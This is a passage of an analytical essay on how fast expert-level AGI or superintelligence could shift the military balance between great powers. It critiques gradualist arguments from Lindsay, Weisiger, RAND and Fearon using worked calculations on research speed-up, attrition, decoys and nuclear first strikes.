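Subtracting one published forecast from another is an unreliable way to estimate a lag. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which the RAND report describes as also requiring economic deployment. The difference is 69 years. A year earlier it was 104 years, from 2060 to 2164, and nothing that happened in between could have made deployment 35 years quicker. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as an example of how much the wording of a question affects the answers. Even with perfect wording, the difference between two medians is not generally the median lag.

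A better approach is to examine the work needed to field a weapon that could change the balance. Suppose a program takes ten years, with four spent on cognitive work, such as design, analysis, software and paperwork, and six on physical work and testing. If AGI makes the cognitive work ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the program takes 6.4 years. A program that starts at the end of 2029 would then finish in the spring of 2036, just too late for the forecast in the example. Making the cognitive work a thousand times faster would save less than another five months, because the physical work and testing would still take six years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole.

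However, better thinking can shorten the six years by reducing the amount of physical work. Suppose they include three years of flight tests, at ten tests a year. If AGI learned enough from simulations and from each flight to need only 15 tests instead of 30, the program would take 4.9 years and finish in late 2034.

How much AGI could speed up military development is disputed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models innovation as a search through hypotheses that have to be tested, and finds a dilemma for people who expect very fast progress. Where the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that picks at random soon finds what works, so intelligence adds little. In one such scenario it speeds up progress only 1.8 times. Intelligence helps much more where there are many possible answers and the evidence is noisy, but in the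 physical world those are the cases where researchers have to run experiments to find out which answer is right. The argument is strongest for new kinds of weapon. Much military testing instead checks whether a known design works in rain, under jamming or after a year in storage, and AGI may be able to predict more of those results from existing records.

A stage-by-stage estimate can also overstate the total time because stages can overlap. Engineers can build the factory while test pilots are still flying the prototype, though they may have to rebuild part of it if the design changes. AGI may also remove a stage. If it wrote software that let existing missiles coordinate their attacks, the state would still have to test and install the software but would not have to build a new missile. AGI might also recommend a different weapon, such as a cheap drone that existing factories can already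 make, instead of a bomber that takes ten years.

The lag therefore depends on the quickest route to a changed military balance, and a careful estimate for one slow program may be a poor guide to it. If five routes each had an independent 15 percent chance of success within six years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 56 percent. They would not be fully independent, since all five might compete for the same test ranges, explosives or skilled workers, and a shortage that stopped one could stop them all. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 15 percent. To defend that figure, a gradualist has to find a bottleneck that every promising route shares.

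Multiplying the chances for successive stages can mislead in the other direction, because a single cause can delay or speed up several stages. If adoption, integration and production each have an even chance of finishing in time, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three do is only 12.5 percent. But a war scare would push a government to hurry all three at once. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50 percent.

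### Reading a low forecast for 2035

A low forecast for 2035 can come from expecting AGI late or never, though it is often misread as evidence that the forecaster expects a long lag between AGI and its military use. The forecaster who gave 7% sounds like a gradualist but thinks AGI would probably change the military balance within six years. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median date for AGI is 2050, would mostly have to give low forecasts for 2035 even if they agreed with Aschenbrenner about everything after AGI. Lindsay's forecast would be close to zero whatever lag he expected, because he all but rules out AGI.

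People make the opposite error when they hear an early date for AGI and assume that the speaker expects upheaval soon after. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to change much outside the computer. She also warns that the people with the shortest timelines disproportionately have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes the interval before anything dramatic happens look longer than it is. One analyst might date AGI to 2028 because software can then do most office work, and expect a lag of eight years. Another might wait for expert-level AI in 2032 and expect a lag of four. Both expect the balance to change in 2036, even though they appear to disagree about arrival and lag.

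Asking about a later date helps to tell forecasters apart. Suppose the 9% forecaster gives a 50% chance that the lag is 22 years or less, the 7% forecaster gives a 95% chance, and neither thinks the lag depends on when AGI arrives. For the end of 2051, when AGI that arrived in 2045 would also have had six years to take effect, the 9% forecaster's answer is 36% and the 7% forecaster's is 72.5%. Their answers differ by 36.5 percentage points, compared with two points for 2035.

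The most direct way to avoid the error is to ask forecasters about the lag. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, what is the chance that the balance has changed by the end of 2035, and what is the chance that it ever changes? The second question distinguishes people who expect a slow change from people who expect none. A forecaster who answers 15% to the first question still has to say why. If the reason is that AI makes too many mistakes for soldiers to rely on it, the forecaster may be thinking of today's AI rather than AGI.

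## Gradualist claims that rest on the limits of present AI

Gradualists made many of their claims about the AI of their day. Some would also hold for AGI and some would not, and the reason behind each claim shows which.

### The substitution test

To test whether a gradualist claim rests on the limits of present AI, we can write it out with its reason, in the form "this will happen, because AI is like that". We then replace "AI" with "a system as capable as a human expert" and record whether the reason stands, weakens or disappears.

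Three invented claims show how expert-level AI would affect some gradualist arguments more than others. The first is that armies will keep human image analysts because AI misses targets that they would spot. An expert-level system would spot the same targets, so this reason disappears. The second is that commanders will be slow to trust AI because it cannot explain its advice. An expert-level system could explain itself as well as a staff officer can, but a commander might doubt that it was giving its real reasons, so this reason weakens. The third is that AI will not win a long war by itself because it cannot fire missiles that nobody has built. This reason stands, because an expert-level system could not fire them either.

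If a reason for not giving a military job to AI would not also count against giving it to a capable human officer, the reason is probably about the weaknesses of present AI.

A writer in War on the Rocks moves from present to future AI in a single sentence, complaining that the debate has misrepresented how AI "currently works" and what its military effects might therefore be "in any conceivable future". The claim about the future does not follow if AGI arrives, because AGI would not work the way AI did when the article appeared. Erskine and Miller avoid this problem in their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war by saying at the start that they are writing about existing technologies.

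The test works only on claims that give a reason for slow change. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, told 80,000 Hours that war could become too fast for humans to control, a point some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", and that getting there might take several decades. It may take that long because AI needs time to improve or because armies need time to change. Early AGI would remove the first delay but leave much of the second, so someone would have to ask Scharre which he meant before applying the test.

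### Judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make the fullest gradualist argument about judgment in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They hold that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear human judgment more valuable. They expect people to matter more in war as armies rely more on AI. In their abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they reject the expectation of "rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in military power".

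Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide an organization's decision-making into four steps: collecting data, making a prediction, judging what to do and acting. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognizing a tank in a photograph. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as prediction gets easier, demand grows for people who can decide what to do with the predictions, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

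However, if commanders can state their judgment precisely in advance, a machine can apply it to thousands of cases without further input from them. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort military tasks by how hard the judgment is and how much data is available.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment that people can define in advance** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
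| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

These claims all assume that AI remains a prediction machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay say so in their 2020 paper, where they attribute the excitement about AI to machine learning and not to progress toward AGI. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay called AGI "still just science fiction". An expert-level system could both make the prediction and work out what to do about it, so better machine prediction would no longer make human judgment more valuable.

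Goldfarb has since helped model a similar case. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2025) finds that AI could completely displace routine knowledge workers in the long run if its efficiency approached that of human geniuses. The model covers people who answer questions, not staff officers, but it shows that human work need not keep gaining value as AI improves.

Part of the argument about judgment survives. Someone still has to decide whether an island is worth a war, because that depends on what a country wants. But Goldfarb and Lindsay also use "judgment" for the skill of carrying out other people's wishes in a confusing situation. Their example is the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices on the spot can have political consequences. He knows what his commanders want and works out what that requires where he is. An expert-level system could do the thinking part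 of his job, which removes the reason to claim that armies will need skilled people throughout the force to guide AI. Political leaders would still have to set the aims, but they do that in every war, and it does not take decades.

Lindsay defends the broader claim, that technology cannot automate the full cycle of a military decision, in the same November 2025 essay that nearly rules out AGI. A reader who assumes AGI before 2030 cannot keep treating AI as a prediction machine, as that forecast allows, and needs another reason to expect people to remain central to military decisions.

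### Whether a machine needs a stake in the outcome

Lindsay's best reply is that it makes no sense to suppose that AGI will arrive. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn", and says that today's language models still cannot make moral and institutional commitments. On this view, judging means caring how things turn out, so a machine with nothing at stake cannot judge, and no machine could match a human expert at every cognitive task.

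The reply works only if a machine has to care in order to do the work. Chess programs win without caring about winning, and a lawyer can write an excellent contract while being indifferent to the client's business. Planning a war may be different. Perhaps an officer notices that a plan is going wrong partly because she dreads what will happen, and a machine without dread would overlook the signs. But then the machine would do worse than she does on hard cases, so it would not be AGI. That is an argument that AGI will come late or never, which the condition that AGI arrives before 2030 sets aside. If the machine does as well as she does without caring, then AGI without a stake in anything is possible and the condition is coherent.

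Lindsay adds that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. He takes his examples from Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, in which leaders cannot trust their intelligence reports but machines kill with great precision. These could both be true, since a missile can hit the exact building it was aimed at even if the intelligence about that building was wrong. Even if the book did contradict itself, that would not undermine the idea of expert-level AI.

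Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, gives a version of the reply that does concern military use. He grants for the sake of argument that AI improves military power and asks how it would affect bargaining between states. A state can show that it is serious by accepting the losses of war. If it sends machines, its opponent cannot tell whether it did so because machines fight better or because it is afraid of losing people. The opponent may then test its will in another way, such as killing civilians. Lindsay cites research finding that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which fits this pattern.

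This argument passes the substitution test because it depends on who risks dying, not on how intelligent the AI is. But it has limited bearing on the military balance. A state whose drones had destroyed an enemy's fleet and army would not need to prove that it could bear losses, although the war might last longer and kill more civilians. Lindsay himself thinks it very unlikely that a state could use AI to fight a war without sacrifice, and the more a state sacrifices, the more it reveals by fighting.

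The reply about caring is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive. If AGI does arrive, only the reply's claim about threats and resolve still applies, and that claim gives little reason to expect a long military lag.

### Scarce data

In *War Is from Mars*, Lindsay lists eight conditions that favor automation with machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and argues that war complicates all of them. The last column of the table applies the substitution test to his reasons.

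| Condition for automation | Lindsay's point about war | If the system is as capable as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact | Disappears, since human experts manage without them |
| Large sets of examples | Every war is unique | Weakens, since experts learn from few wars but still need facts about this one |
| Clear goals and feedback | Aims are vague, disputed and changing | Weakens, since experts can work with vague aims but leaders must settle disputes |
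| No long reasoning that needs common sense | Command decisions depend on it | Disappears |
| No need to explain decisions | Commanders demand reasons, and courts-martial investigate | Weakens, since the system could give reasons but someone must still answer for the result |
| Tolerance for error | Armies accept many errors, but few in nuclear operations or hostage rescues | Stands, since experts make errors too |
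| A problem that changes slowly | War changes constantly | Weakens, since experts adapt once they learn of the change |
| No physical skill or mobility | War is physically demanding | Stands, since AGI covers only work done on a computer |

The row about examples needs more explanation because people use "scarce data" to mean either that an AI has too few past cases to learn from or that it lacks facts about the war it is in.

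The shortage of past cases comes up in the debate over what the Pentagon should buy. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an article Panter co-wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes companies' claims that their language models could replace intelligence analysts immediately. It points out that such models need enormous, clean and secure training sets, which the Defense Department often lacks. It also cites research suggesting that there is not yet enough data to place much trust in the decisions of an autonomous air-defense network larger than Israel's Iron Dome.

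Neither point is a reason to expect AGI to fail. An officer can become an expert planner without having fought the enemy she is planning against. An AI system that matched her would have either found enough examples or learned to plan with as few as she had. The claim is already weaker because developers no longer train a separate model for every task. The Belfer Center describes how general-purpose models first learn broad patterns, and users can then customize them for military work.

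Missing facts would remain a problem for AGI. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that a political disagreement kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days before the 1962 missile crisis. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, says a system trained only on past data would tend to make the same mistake. But the analysts who made it were human experts who needed the photographs, and AGI without them might do no better and no worse.

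A Cold War case contains both kinds of claim. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars* retells his objections. The designers could not know how enemy missiles and decoys would behave until the day of the battle, and they could not test the software under realistic conditions. When software failed on a Navy ship, programmers could fly out by helicopter and fix it, but a missile battle would be over in 30 to 90 minutes. An expert-level AI system might repair the software in that time, which would weaken the objection about repairs, but it still would not know about a decoy that nobody had ever seen.

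### Hallucination and other mistakes

Panter's other objection is the "hallucination problem inherent in current models", meaning their tendency to invent false information. Because this objection is about current models, a gradualist who applies it to 2030 has to explain why the problem would still exist then.

Hallucination is a serious problem at present. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up, leading models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invent answers up to 94 percent of the time. A human planner who invented facts that often would be fired, so a system that did the same would not be as capable as a human expert and would not count as AGI. These figures are therefore evidence about when AGI will arrive,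 but they don't support gradualism once it has.

Ordinary mistakes do not disappear, because experts make them too. In a 2024 evaluation, the Pentagon's targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Project Maven says it has since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. If each target needed one identification, a system as accurate as the analysts would make 800 mistakes a day at that speed. Unreliability therefore becomes a weaker reason for gradualism but still has some force, because an army that makes more decisions also makes more errors unless it uses some of the extra capacity for checking.

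Some claims about present AI were out of date by 2026. In *War Is from Mars*, Lindsay thought the most promising military uses were in logistics, administration and other work that resembles civilian office work. In 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, American commanders used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The view that AI only makes predictions is also out of date. OpenAI says its frontier systems plan, reason and coordinate. OpenAI is describing its own products, but METR also found that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that models can now contribute to long technical work.

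The war did not refute the claim about reliability. It showed that an army will use AI to choose targets at great speed, but not how well the AI chose them. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

### An expert that is easy to deceive

The definition of AGI covers every cognitive task, including spotting tricks. But in practice, people would probably recognize AGI by its average scores, and a system could score well while having a weakness that only an enemy would look for.

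Suppose two systems each identify 84 percent of vehicles correctly. One makes its mistakes more or less at random, while the other misses every vehicle painted in a certain pattern, which was on 16 percent of the test vehicles. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on all his tanks and hide them from the second system. Every copy of the software would have the same flaw, whereas a thousand human analysts would not all make the same mistake. Plans are also harder to score than photographs. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, argues that asking whether AI is reliable works reasonably well when the AI classifies objects but less well when it generates plans.

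Goldfarb and Lindsay's account of the enemy would remain strong if AGI were like the second system. They expect a clever opponent to change the problem the AI has learned to solve, by inventing tactics it has not seen, pursuing unexpected aims or poisoning its data. Weisiger also expects opponents to exploit blind spots. Systems can fail badly even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kane and Chaudhry recount that American Patriot air-defense batteries running mostly on automatic shot down two friendly jets over Iraq in 2003, one British and one American, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later concluded that the operators could not challenge the sensor readings once the system's assumptions no longer held.

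An army with an AGI of this kind would have to test it against people trying to deceive it. The army would also want human officers, or AI built in a different way, to check the decisions that an enemy had most reason to manipulate. Those precautions take time, so this part of the gradualist case holds, though the claims about training sets and everyday hallucination would still fail. An enemy would also risk making a trick useless by using it, because once the army found the trick it could correct every copy of its software, while an army of people would have to retrain everyone.

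### Ability and authority

A system may be able to make a decision well and still lack the authority to make it, because people grant that authority. American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Using an expert-level system would not change these requirements, since human experts also need the commander's approval.

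Brenner expects that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it. This could be true even if the machines made better decisions than people. A president might insist on deciding personally whether to sink a Chinese aircraft carrier because voters can remove a president, or because an ally would refuse to join a war that software had started.

Governments can also change their minds about authority quickly. Anthropic wanted to keep the right to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered departments to end contracts with companies that restrict what the government can do with their technology. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, not how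 capable the model was. The memorandum removed one obstacle to letting machines make targeting decisions, but did not itself give them that authority.

How much time human approval adds depends on what the reviewer does. Intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If a careful review takes ten minutes, that pace requires about 167 reviewers working at once. If it takes 20 seconds, six are enough. +972 Magazine reported that human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision when using Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes parts of the magazine's account. People can also lose authority over decisions without any change in the rules. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes elements of judgment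 moving into the system while people formally keep the decision.

Even if AGI arrives early, governments will still have to choose how much authority to give it, so gradualists can still appeal to that choice. To show that it will delay military adoption for long, they have to argue that governments will insist on slow reviews, even in a war they might lose.

### Two errors in using the test

A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that AI will not bring rapid robotic wars, because machines depend on human judgment. Much of that argument fails if AGI arrives. The prediction could still come true because missiles run out, defenders adapt or governments refuse to let machines fire, but it would need a better argument to support it. Brenner's view that AI will not end surprise attacks is similar. His point about systems that learn only from history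 may not apply to AGI, but an enemy who hides his preparations can surprise anyone.

The other mistake is to let an author redefine AGI after granting it. Brenner argues that AGI would not solve the problem of surprise. He defines AGI as AI capable of human thought and emotion but more powerful than any human brain, and argues that because it is humanlike, it will have quirks and biases. Expert-level AGI doesn't need emotions, so a reader who has granted only expert-level AGI should not accept this inference. Lindsay could similarly say that a system that planned campaigns as well as any general was not AGI because it did not care who won, but that definition would not make its plans any worse.

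People who expect rapid change can make the mistake too. When told that an expert-level system could be deceived, or could not know where a submarine was hiding, they may answer that a real AGI would be smart enough to find out. That answer assumes superintelligence rather than the expert-level system under discussion.

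## What AGI would change against a capable opponent

Even if an expert-level system works, enemies can't easily fool it, and a government has authorized it to plan a war, how much it helps still depends on the opponent. If the advantage is too small to change the outcome of any war, it doesn't matter how soon the system arrives.

Weisiger makes the fullest case that the gain from AGI would be modest. He considers two ways AGI could outperform human officers, by making better decisions and by making faster ones, and argues that capable opponents limit both.

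### Better decisions

The argument about better decisions comes from game theory. When each side tries to guess the other's next move, a sensible player picks at random among several good options (a mixed strategy). Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time against an opponent who does this.

In an invented example, an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can send its one reserve force to either place. The attack succeeds 80 percent of the time if the reserve is elsewhere and 20 percent of the time if it is there. If the defender chooses by coin toss, the attack succeeds half the time wherever it comes. AGI can't improve the attacker's odds by reasoning better, because a coin toss has no pattern.

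However, flipping a coin protects the defender only until the reserve moves. If AGI sorted satellite images and radio intercepts well enough to locate the reserve nine times in ten, and the attacker could wait for that information before committing its forces, the attack would succeed 74 percent of the time. AGI might also raise the attacker's odds in both places. If better coordination of artillery and aircraft raised them to 95 and 60 percent, an attacker with no idea where the reserve was would win 77.5 percent of the time. Randomizing therefore limits what an army gains from predicting its enemy's choices, but it does much less against an army that can locate its enemy or fight better.

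Weisiger uses Germany's defeat of France in 1940 as his historical case. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come. But if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and turned the forces entering the Low Countries toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. He writes that AGI might have picked the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still have failed.

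That supports his claim that AGI cannot guarantee victory. It is weaker evidence that AGI's advantage would be small, because Germany did defeat a great power in about six weeks. A gamble can still change the military balance, because a government that would refuse a plan with a one-in-three chance of success might accept one with a two-in-three chance.

### Firepower and adaptation

Weisiger also argues that heavy firepower makes it dangerous to gather forces in one place. Defenders spread out under cover, use several kinds of weapon together, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate the whole battle might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

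Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, but he thinks drone swarms can make offensives effective again if commanders have a clear concept for using them. He explores how American forces might do this in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. If he is right, better weapons and tactics could prevent the heavy losses attackers have suffered in recent wars. This would not by itself favor the first state with AGI, since a rival with slightly weaker AI might have good swarms too.

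On speed, Weisiger concedes that AGI might direct swarms that overwhelm local defenses, or watch the battlefield so closely that nothing on it could hide. The conditions that make offensives so hard might then no longer apply. But he argues that opponents adapt, and that any technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with targeted jamming and simple netting.

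How well adaptation protects an opponent depends on its speed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the side with AGI introduces a new swarm tactic every four weeks. An opponent that needs one week to counter each tactic is at a disadvantage a quarter of the time. If it needs three weeks, that rises to three-quarters, and if it needs more than four, it never catches up. Some counters, such as hanging nets over a road, take little thought and work against many kinds of software. Others require engineers to analyze a drone's signals, and an army without AGI would fall behind in developing those.

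How much AGI would help also depends on the rival's own AI. Weisiger expects many of the benefits of speed to be available well before AGI, so the right comparison is between an army with AGI and one with AI slightly short of it. He thinks the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't would keep growing, but that AGI would give a smaller, though real, advantage over an advanced military without it.

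In the longer term, he expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take. A stronger defense could change the military balance. If AI-run defenses stopped a great power from seizing an island it could once have taken, the defender would be able to win a war it would previously have lost. So even if AGI favors defenders, that is no reason to expect the balance to stay the same.

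The table shows how Weisiger's main points about the battlefield hold up under the baseline and under the stronger assumption.

| Point | With expert-level AGI | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents randomize | Holds against prediction, but weakens if AGI locates forces after they move | A random choice stays unpredictable, but every choice might now be a bad one |
| Dispersed defenses are costly to break | Mostly holds, unless swarms restore the offense | Could fail if the state built sensors or weapons that nobody had foreseen |
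| Innovations meet counters | Holds if the rival adapts almost as fast | Probably fails against a rival without comparable AI, except for simple physical counters |
| AI has blind spots | Holds, especially when AGI is new | Weakens, though users might be unable to confirm that the blind spots had gone |

### Numbers against quality

In January 2026, Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND reached conclusions similar to Weisiger's by another route. A notice from MIT's Security Studies Program, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), describes their report as a framework and a preliminary assessment. The report divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by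 Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study examines how warfare changes when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. That makes it more useful here than a study of today's software.

In the first contest, the RAND team expects quantity to gain a significant edge over quality. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog illustrates the finding with an example in which 950 enemy drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone.

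The result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. The law assumes that each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* are the effectiveness of each aircraft, then:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle, so a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because extra aircraft add firepower and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. The 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the 950 drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500. When the last fighter is gone, √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 drones remain.

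ScienceBlog says the fighters can kill nine enemies for each fighter lost, but under this law they do so only when the two sides are equal in number. When 300 fighters face 950 drones, they begin by killing about 2.8 drones for each fighter lost, and they average about 2.2 over the whole battle. If they killed nine for one throughout, they would win easily.

The ratio of nine comes from Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which the RAND team credits with roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have offset it, because three squared is nine. The team also suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality a state can have over a sophisticated peer.

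AI could make such numbers affordable. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

The drones' victory depends heavily on the law's assumptions. It assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy aircraft and switch to a new target as soon as one falls, and that neither side runs out of missiles, retreats or receives reinforcements. If the 950 drones arrived in two equal waves, the fighters would defeat both by the same equations and finish with about 200 aircraft. If the fight broke up into one-on-one duels, each side's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the fighters would win with about 194 left. Weisiger's warning about massed forces also applies, because gathering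 950 drones, perhaps at a few airfields, would give the enemy a target.

AGI could also make the fighters more effective. In the example, they need to be just over ten times as effective as the drones to win, and at twelve times they would have about 122 left. New software might provide that effectiveness without any new aircraft. But under the square law, quality is a poor substitute for quantity. A one-third improvement in effectiveness is worth only about 15 percent more aircraft, and an enemy with ten times as many aircraft cancels a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness.

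These calculations suggest that, with expert-level AGI, the advantage goes to a state that can build a large force, whether or not it had AGI first. Superintelligence might exceed the nine-to-one ceiling. That ceiling comes from contests between engineers of roughly equal ability, so it is weak evidence about a contest between human engineers and a superintelligence.

### Finding an enemy who uses AI to hide

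AI will help armies find targets by quickly combining reports from many sensors. The RAND team expects opponents to answer with deception. ScienceBlog describes the team's idea of a "fog of war machine", software that directs decoys, fakes radio traffic, moves troops when satellites are out of view, and reveals some real forces to add confusion.

An article in War on the Rocks uses the same term for automated deception planners and explains why better detection software may not defeat them. Such software has to learn from genuine examples, and an army could limit how many its enemy collects, for instance by adding signs of forgery to its own genuine signals.

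When an army uses decoys against an enemy's AI, the advantage can shift a long way in either direction, depending on which side improves faster. Suppose the army hides 50 missile launchers among 450 decoys, and the AI recognizes 90 percent of the launchers but mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for launchers. It will flag 45 of each, so the enemy has to fire at 90 targets to hit 45 launchers. If better decoys fool the AI half the time, the enemy has to fire at 270. If AGI instead cuts the share of decoys mistaken for launchers to 2 percent, 54 shots are enough.

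The RAND team gives a mathematical reason why finding targets will stay difficult. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. But this applies to the hardest cases, and a commander rarely needs a perfect solution. A good approximation may be enough to aim a missile. The team's other reason, that an AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have, is stronger and also holds for superintelligence.

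The argument has less force if only one side has AGI, because in RAND's account the hider uses AI to plan the deception. A rival with much weaker AI could still use decoys, but its deception would probably be less convincing. The side with AGI would be better at both hiding and finding until the rival caught up.

The command contest makes less difference to the size of the advantage. A Homeland Security Newswire article with the same title as the RAND report lists among its findings that "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, will remain desirable. However capable it was, a single AGI at headquarters could not run every battle, because headquarters and forward units each have information the other lacks. Better communications would help if they survived enemy jamming.

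The RAND team concludes that the side that manages the transition best might gain more than the side with the most advanced algorithm, so a rival that adopts AGI faster could overtake the side that invented it. The team advises the United States not to count on an unassailable lead from getting there first.

### How a short lead could become decisive

Aschenbrenner reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes superintelligence. He expects it to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a state that started slightly ahead would soon have an entirely different generation of weapons.

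The value of a lead depends on how much AGI speeds up research. If research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the present speed, and a two-year lead equals twenty. If it becomes twice as fast, a six-month lead equals only one year. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on research accelerating greatly. Expert-level AGI might speed up research that much, since many copies could do the work of good researchers at once, but only in fields where a shortage of researchers is the main constraint.

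Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft routed Iraq's large army and lost few soldiers. Weisiger, discussing the later Iraq War, concludes that militaries unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. Iraq was a poor test of how a well-prepared great power would fare. But modern great powers have rarely been twenty years apart in technology, so there is also little historical evidence that a prepared army would survive such a gap.

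Fast research alone would not give a state a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* points out that rivals could keep up with gradual gains, so the gains would have to come abruptly. The leader would also have to turn its designs into working weapons, keep control of its own AI, and be able to use the system before a rival stole or matched it. The paper then uses the assumption of a decisive advantage to argue against racing for one. If superintelligence would be decisive and governments understood this, the state that was behind would have reason to attack before the leader finished.

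### Nuclear retaliation

The last condition is that the leader can escape nuclear retaliation. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that it can't. He contends that AGI will not make possible a reliable "splendid first strike", which would destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them, or a perfect defense against those weapons. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test them realistically. The rival can use decoys, randomize its movements, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

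A first strike would need near-perfect reliability to destroy an opponent's entire missile force. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher before it fires. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.99 percent chance against each one. Demonstrating that reliability with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The attacker could practice on imitations, but it could not run even one realistic test against the enemy's real force.

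Aschenbrenner's answer is missile defense with mass-produced interceptors. If this second layer stopped 95 percent of the surviving missiles, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent.

But that lower figure assumes that the defenses work as expected in their first real battle and that each missile's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. A decoy that fooled one interceptor might fool thousands. The rival could also see the defenses being built and add missiles or prepare to deliver weapons by aircraft or ship. Superintelligence might correctly predict the outcome without a test, but a president would have to risk whole cities on that prediction. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders taking that risk while nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

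Fearon argues that even a state with a massive conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This is a convincing argument against the claim that expert-level AGI would give a decisive military advantage, but it gives much less reason to think the conventional balance would hold. Great powers could still fight over an ally, an island or a sea lane, and Weisiger agrees that they care about many issues where nuclear weapons do not guarantee peace. AGI could let one of them win such a war while both kept their nuclear deterrents. The loser might threaten to use nuclear weapons, which would limit how far the winner dared to go.

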